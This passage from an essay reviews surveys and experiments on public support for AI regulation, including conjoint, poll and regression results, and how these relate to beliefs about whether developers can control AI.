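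None of these experiments included a developer who could not have foreseen the failure, or one who knew only that surprises were likely. None described the same failure to some readers as an emergent ability and to others as an ordinary fault. Bender's fear is therefore still mostly untested. It may also apply more to some people than others. People who think programmers write a chatbot's answers have a simple reason to blame the developer for a bad one. If they learn that nobody wrote it, they lose that reason, and they may not find a better one unless they also learn that developers expect surprises.

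## From beliefs about control to support for regulation

People who doubt that developers control AI can favor different policies, or none, although their doubt would seem likely to make them want stricter rules.

If people think developers can't foresee what their next model will be able to do, they have a reason to support a slowdown, or a ban on larger models until somebody can predict their abilities. If they also think companies can restrain a model after discovering what it does, compulsory tests before release may be enough for them.

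Her brother thinks that programmers write every skill into a chatbot, so he sees any harm as the company's doing. He may favour liability, which lets a company build what it likes but makes it pay for any damage. He would see no need for a ban, because a company with full control can leave out dangerous skills. If he distrusts the company, he may still want an inspector to check that it has left them out.

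Their father thinks that nobody in a company or a government can control AI. That might make him want to stop its development, or it might leave him resigned, since there is little point in supporting rules that nobody can enforce. The truck driver who told the AP that he could do nothing to control AI sounded a little like him.

Doubt about control can therefore raise support for regulation in some people and lower it in others. If the two effects are about equally large, a survey will show no overall relationship, even if the belief strongly affects each person's support.

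### Safety or innovation in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. They ran it in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Each proposal for regulating AI specified whether the rules would aim to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. For example, a participant might choose between a government's national rules for safety and technology firms' international rules for innovation. Each participant judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a short text on the benefits and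 risks in each area.

The features vary at random, so safety proposals come with government authority as often as innovation proposals do. If people choose safety proposals more often, it must be because of their aim. People chose about 56% of proposals that aimed at safety and about 44% of those that aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 points. The other two features each made a difference of about 3 points, in favour of government authority and international rules.

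These figures understate the preference for safety. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice, which moves both figures towards 50. In the other 57%, people must have chosen safety about 61% of the time, since 0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × 61 is about 56. Careless answers also move the figures towards 50. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

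The gap between safety and innovation was 22 points in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany and 17 in the United States, but only 3 in India and 1 in China, where it could be due to chance.

Before asking people to choose between regulations, Lundgren and Tallberg asked them how predictable or unpredictable AI's consequences are "for human society". People who called them unpredictable preferred safety over innovation more strongly than people who called them predictable, though the paper shows this difference only in a chart and doesn't state its size. The correlation between finding the consequences unpredictable and agreeing that AI requires regulation was −0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. So people who found the consequences unpredictable were, if anything, slightly less likely to say that AI requires regulation, although they cared more about safety when choosing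 between regulations.

Doubt about AI's predictability may have both raised and lowered support for regulation, so that the effects cancelled out. People who found AI's consequences unpredictable also had less confidence in their government (a correlation of −0.25), so some may have wanted protection without expecting the state to provide it. The response scales may also explain the result. The top answers were "very predictable" on one and "strongly agree" on the other, so anyone who ticked the top of every scale would appear to find AI predictable and want it regulated.

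However, the question was about AI's consequences for society, not about what models can do. A company might know exactly how well its model translates without knowing how many translators will lose their jobs. A surprising new ability might also have no social consequences. Someone who calls AI's consequences unpredictable may be thinking about elections or the economy, and may still believe that developers understand their models well.

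The experiment also can't show who would prefer a ban or no regulation, because every choice was between two kinds of regulation. The ratings suggest few people found the choice objectionable. Even the least popular combination, national rules that technology firms write to promote innovation, would average about 4.5 on a seven-point scale of support.

### Trust, risk and stricter measures

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed answers that 1,099 US adults gave to the AIMS survey between May and July 2023. They scored support for slowing AI down through public campaigns and government regulation, and separately scored support for banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

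They then estimated how well trust and perceived risk predicted each score. Their measure of risk combined four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, other Americans and future generations. The first two columns of figures leave out perceived risk, and the last two include it.

| | Slowdown | Ban | Slowdown, with risk included | Ban, with risk included |
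|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government on AI | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | +0.05 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | +0.49 | +0.59 |

The figures are standardised coefficients. The −0.27 means that among people who match on everything else in the calculation, including age, education and politics, those whose trust in AI companies is one standard deviation higher have support for a slowdown that is 0.27 standard deviations lower. All the coefficients except the +0.05 are statistically significant. Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor, and each additional point on its seven-point scale is associated with about 0.6 points more support for a ban.

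The measure of trust in companies includes the most direct question about developer control in any of these surveys. Respondents said whether they trusted that an AI's creators "can control all current and future versions" of it. "No" counted as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. The paper gives the average as 4.84, which would mean that more people said yes than no. The 4.84 is probably a copying error, because it and its standard deviation are identical to those for a question about governments, and it doesn't fit the average for the whole measure. Working back from the overall average gives about 3.4 for this question, which means "no" outnumbered "yes" by about 20 percentage points.

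In 2023, more Americans doubted developers' control than trusted it, at least when asked about every future version. Someone could reasonably trust OpenAI to control the current ChatGPT and still answer "no". Bullock and colleagues also averaged answers to this question with answers to two others, about trust in companies generally and whether creators put safety over profits. The −0.27 therefore combines doubt about companies' ability with doubt about their motives.

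On its own, trust in government had almost no relationship with support for a slowdown or a ban (correlations of −0.05 and −0.01). People who trust the government also tend to trust companies and AI, which goes with less support for restrictions. More trust in government goes with more support only when trust in companies and in AI is held constant.

Two of the three questions in the government measure asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used only the third, which asked about trust, the coefficients for the two policies fell from 0.23 and 0.20 to 0.09 each. Much of the link between the measure and support for regulation therefore seems to come from whether people think regulation can work. This is the best evidence here for resignation, since people who doubt that governments can enforce rules on AI seem less inclined to ask for them.

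### Why trust in companies matters in only one of the studies

Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. People with high trust scored 0.13 points higher than people with low trust on the seven-point scale, with a margin of error of 0.16. Controlling for perceived risk doesn't explain this result, because the simple correlation between trust and support was also small, at 0.04. In the American data, trust had a correlation of −0.41 with support for a slowdown and −0.26 with support for a ban.

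The more likely reason is that people were asked to support different policies. Someone who trusts OpenAI can easily agree that "AI requires regulation", expecting sensible rules that a good company would follow anyway. But a slowdown or a ban would stop the company from doing something she trusts it to do well. Trust did affect who people thought should write the rules. People with high trust in technology companies still preferred government authority, but only slightly, and less than others did.

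The two measures of trust also differ. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in technology companies in general, which may bring phones and search engines to mind, whereas the American questions were about AI companies and their ability to control what they build. The effect of trust may also vary by country. In India and South Africa especially, people trust technology companies more than their governments, and they may not associate support for regulation with distrust of companies.

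### Hearing arguments for and against

Most polls record the impressions people already have, but for *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 adults before asking their views. The researchers explained that AI programs learn from examples and that some had broken regulations without being told to. They also said that some experts fear future programs could become uncontrollable, while others think this fear is exaggerated.

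The main proposal would require tests for AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. The government or an approved third party would run the tests, and a program that failed could not go into general use. Respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against it. The table shows some of them.

| Argument | Found it convincing | Found it very convincing |
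|---|---|---|
| For: AI could harm millions, even in ways nobody can yet anticipate | 83% | 39% |
| For: companies cut corners on safety testing to beat competitors | 84% | 40% |
| For: AI errors have already done widespread harm | 84% | 47% |
| Against: companies are already legally liable for unintended harm | 62% | 20% |
| Against: the industry can deal with risks faster than the government | 64% | 22% |

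After weighing all ten arguments, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it, so the support doesn't come only from people who haven't heard the objections. Most respondents found the argument about unforeseen harm convincing, but no more so than the one about cutting corners, and more people found the argument about past errors very convincing. These results don't suggest that doubt about foresight is the main reason for wanting tests, though each argument made several claims at once.

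At least 41% of respondents must have both favoured compulsory tests and found the liability argument convincing, so many didn't see liability as an alternative to testing. Holding both views is sensible, since tests can't prevent every accident and somebody has to pay for the damage when one happens.

A later argument, more closely related to emergence, was that tests can't cover every possible output, so the government also needs to see the data that trained the program. Among respondents, 78% found this convincing, and 74% then favoured making companies disclose information about training. Testing does have this limit, but seeing the data would help less than the argument implies, since Owain Evans's team found that harmless-looking data can have bad effects.

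The Program for Public Consultation did not include a group that answered without the briefing, so the survey can't show whether the information changed anyone's mind. The tests in the main proposal were for legality, good practice, security and bias, so a respondent could support all of them without having heard that chatbots acquire unplanned abilities.

### How advocates word their questions

Groups that campaign for stricter rules have asked more directly about control. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is "proven safe and controllable", or that nobody should ever develop it.

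This figure combines two different views. Someone who wants to wait for proof presumably thinks control is possible, or at least that somebody could demonstrate it. Someone who says "never" may think it isn't possible, or may not want superhuman AI even under perfect control. For expert-level AI, where the institute reports the two answers separately, 40% wanted to wait for proof and 17% said never. "Safe and controllable" also joins two conditions, since a model could be fully under its developer's control and still be dangerous if the developer had bad intentions.

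In the same survey, 73% wanted strong regulation, and about half expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards. At least about a fifth of respondents must therefore have wanted strong regulation despite expecting minimal safeguards.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives results from 1,007 likely voters whom the institute polled on 10 and 11 June 2026. Three of its statements about control won overwhelming agreement:

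- 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it.
- 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.
- 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch".

The first statement combines a belief with a demand, so someone who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to look into it can't answer accurately. The second assumes that companies can't yet show they are in control. None of the three mentions a drawback or an opposing view, and people who tend to agree with statements will have agreed with all of them. Support was lower when the AI Policy Institute gave arguments from both sides. Government safety testing got 59% support and 23% opposition, and a formal safety review got 65% and 19%. These policies differ from those in the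 three statements, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

In the poll's most useful questions, people chose between two approaches at a time. One approach, "guardrails," meant compulsory safety measures, including some to keep AI from evading human control. Another was a ban on building AI more powerful than today's systems until research proved it safe.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
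|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Voters preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to a ban by 66% to 21%, so advocates and opponents of a ban could each truthfully cite a majority. At least 42% of voters wanted some restriction but chose the ban only when the alternative was no regulation.

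The last choice also gives some evidence about belief in control, because guardrails make sense only if developers can build restraints that work. Some of the 66% who preferred guardrails may believe developers can, while others may dislike bans or fear falling behind China. Doubt that such restraints would work is a plausible reason for the 21% who preferred the ban, but the institute didn't ask why they chose it.

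The choices did not test whether people who believe developers have full control prefer liability, because no option let developers build freely while making them liable for the harm. The "no regulation" option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users.

### Whom people would put in charge

People who doubt that companies will control AI may still disagree about who should. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research organisation RAND. On a ten-point scale, 48% gave the highest rating to the importance of having a "responsible entity" monitor and oversee the most capable AI. The phrase is hard to object to because "responsible" already implies that the entity would do the job well.

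Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, and the most common answer was "none of the above". Those who chose an institution most often picked partnerships between countries or between government and business. The question was about running AI rather than regulating it, and a person might want a company to run a system and a government to inspect it.

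Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. Respondents could also have meant that nobody deserves trust with such a machine, which would be close to resignation. The paper's analysis gives some support to the first reading. Relative to "none of the above", each extra point of importance that people gave to oversight was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership, 12% higher odds of choosing the US government, and 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. If most people who chose "none of the above" were worried and had given up on every institution, one would expect those who cared most about oversight to choose it more often.

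By contrast, people who feared Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. This may help explain why Americans in the seven-country study had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

### Does belief drive policy views?

People who see AI as risky support more restrictions, but this doesn't prove that the belief leads to the policy view. Bullock and colleagues measured both in one survey and say they could not test for causes. Lundgren and Tallberg ran an experiment, but they varied the proposals rather than people's beliefs. They can therefore show that aiming at safety makes a proposal more popular, but not that finding AI unpredictable makes a person prefer safety.

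Support for a ban could instead lead people to believe that AI is dangerous. Someone who hates the chatbot that replaced her bank's telephone line may want a ban first, and then agree that AI is dangerous because that justifies the ban. Answering habits can also create a link. In the American survey, agreeing with any statement about risk or bans raised the respondent's score, so people who agree with everything would score high on both. One of the three statements about slowing AI down was worded the opposite way, which makes the slowdown score less vulnerable to this habit. Perceived risk predicted support for a slowdown somewhat less strongly than support for bans (0.49 against 0.59), as one would expect if habit accounted for part of the link.

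A third factor could also produce both views. If general distrust of companies correlates at 0.65 with doubt about control and at 0.65 with support for a slowdown, then doubt and support will correlate at about 0.42 (0.65 × 0.65) even if nothing else connects them. That is as strong as the relationship between distrust of AI companies and support for a slowdown in the American data.

Distrust is probably the most serious rival explanation. Judging by the reliability that Bullock and colleagues report, the three questions in their measure of trust in companies correlated at about 0.5 on average, so people who doubted that developers can control AI also tended to doubt their motives. But distrust can't account for everything, because perceived risk strongly predicted support for restrictions even among people with equal trust. The AIMS data are public, so a researcher could easily test whether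 the question about control predicts support for a slowdown once the other two questions are taken separately. We would learn more about developer control from that test than from any of these studies.

Fear for jobs could also contribute to support for regulation, since people who agree that AI may harm them personally might be thinking of their salaries. Bullock and colleagues did not ask a question about jobs that would separate this fear from others. In the seven-country study, though, the preference for safety was about as strong for policing (a gap of 12 points) and warfare (14) as for the workplace (12). Support for regulation was also highest among people aged 65 and over, who have the least reason to worry about their own careers. Fear for jobs therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause.

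Party explains even less. In the Maryland survey, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favoured compulsory testing. Independents were lower, at 63%, but were also less convinced by nearly every argument on either side, so they may just be less engaged. Bullock and colleagues found that conservatives were slightly more favourable to bans, but the difference was not significant after they controlled for perceived risk. The party gap was wider in the AI Policy Institute's poll, which offered a starker choice between a ban and no regulation. The ban was preferred by 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans.

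Experiments can separate these explanations. In one, reading about AI's risks slightly raised support for federal regulation, so information can change policy views, but the article was not about developers' control. A better experiment would have people read a story about a company that either foresaw or missed a new ability, then answer separate questions on tests, liability and a ban. Researchers could test for resignation by telling half the readers of each version that governments had enforced similar rules, and the other half that governments had tried and failed.
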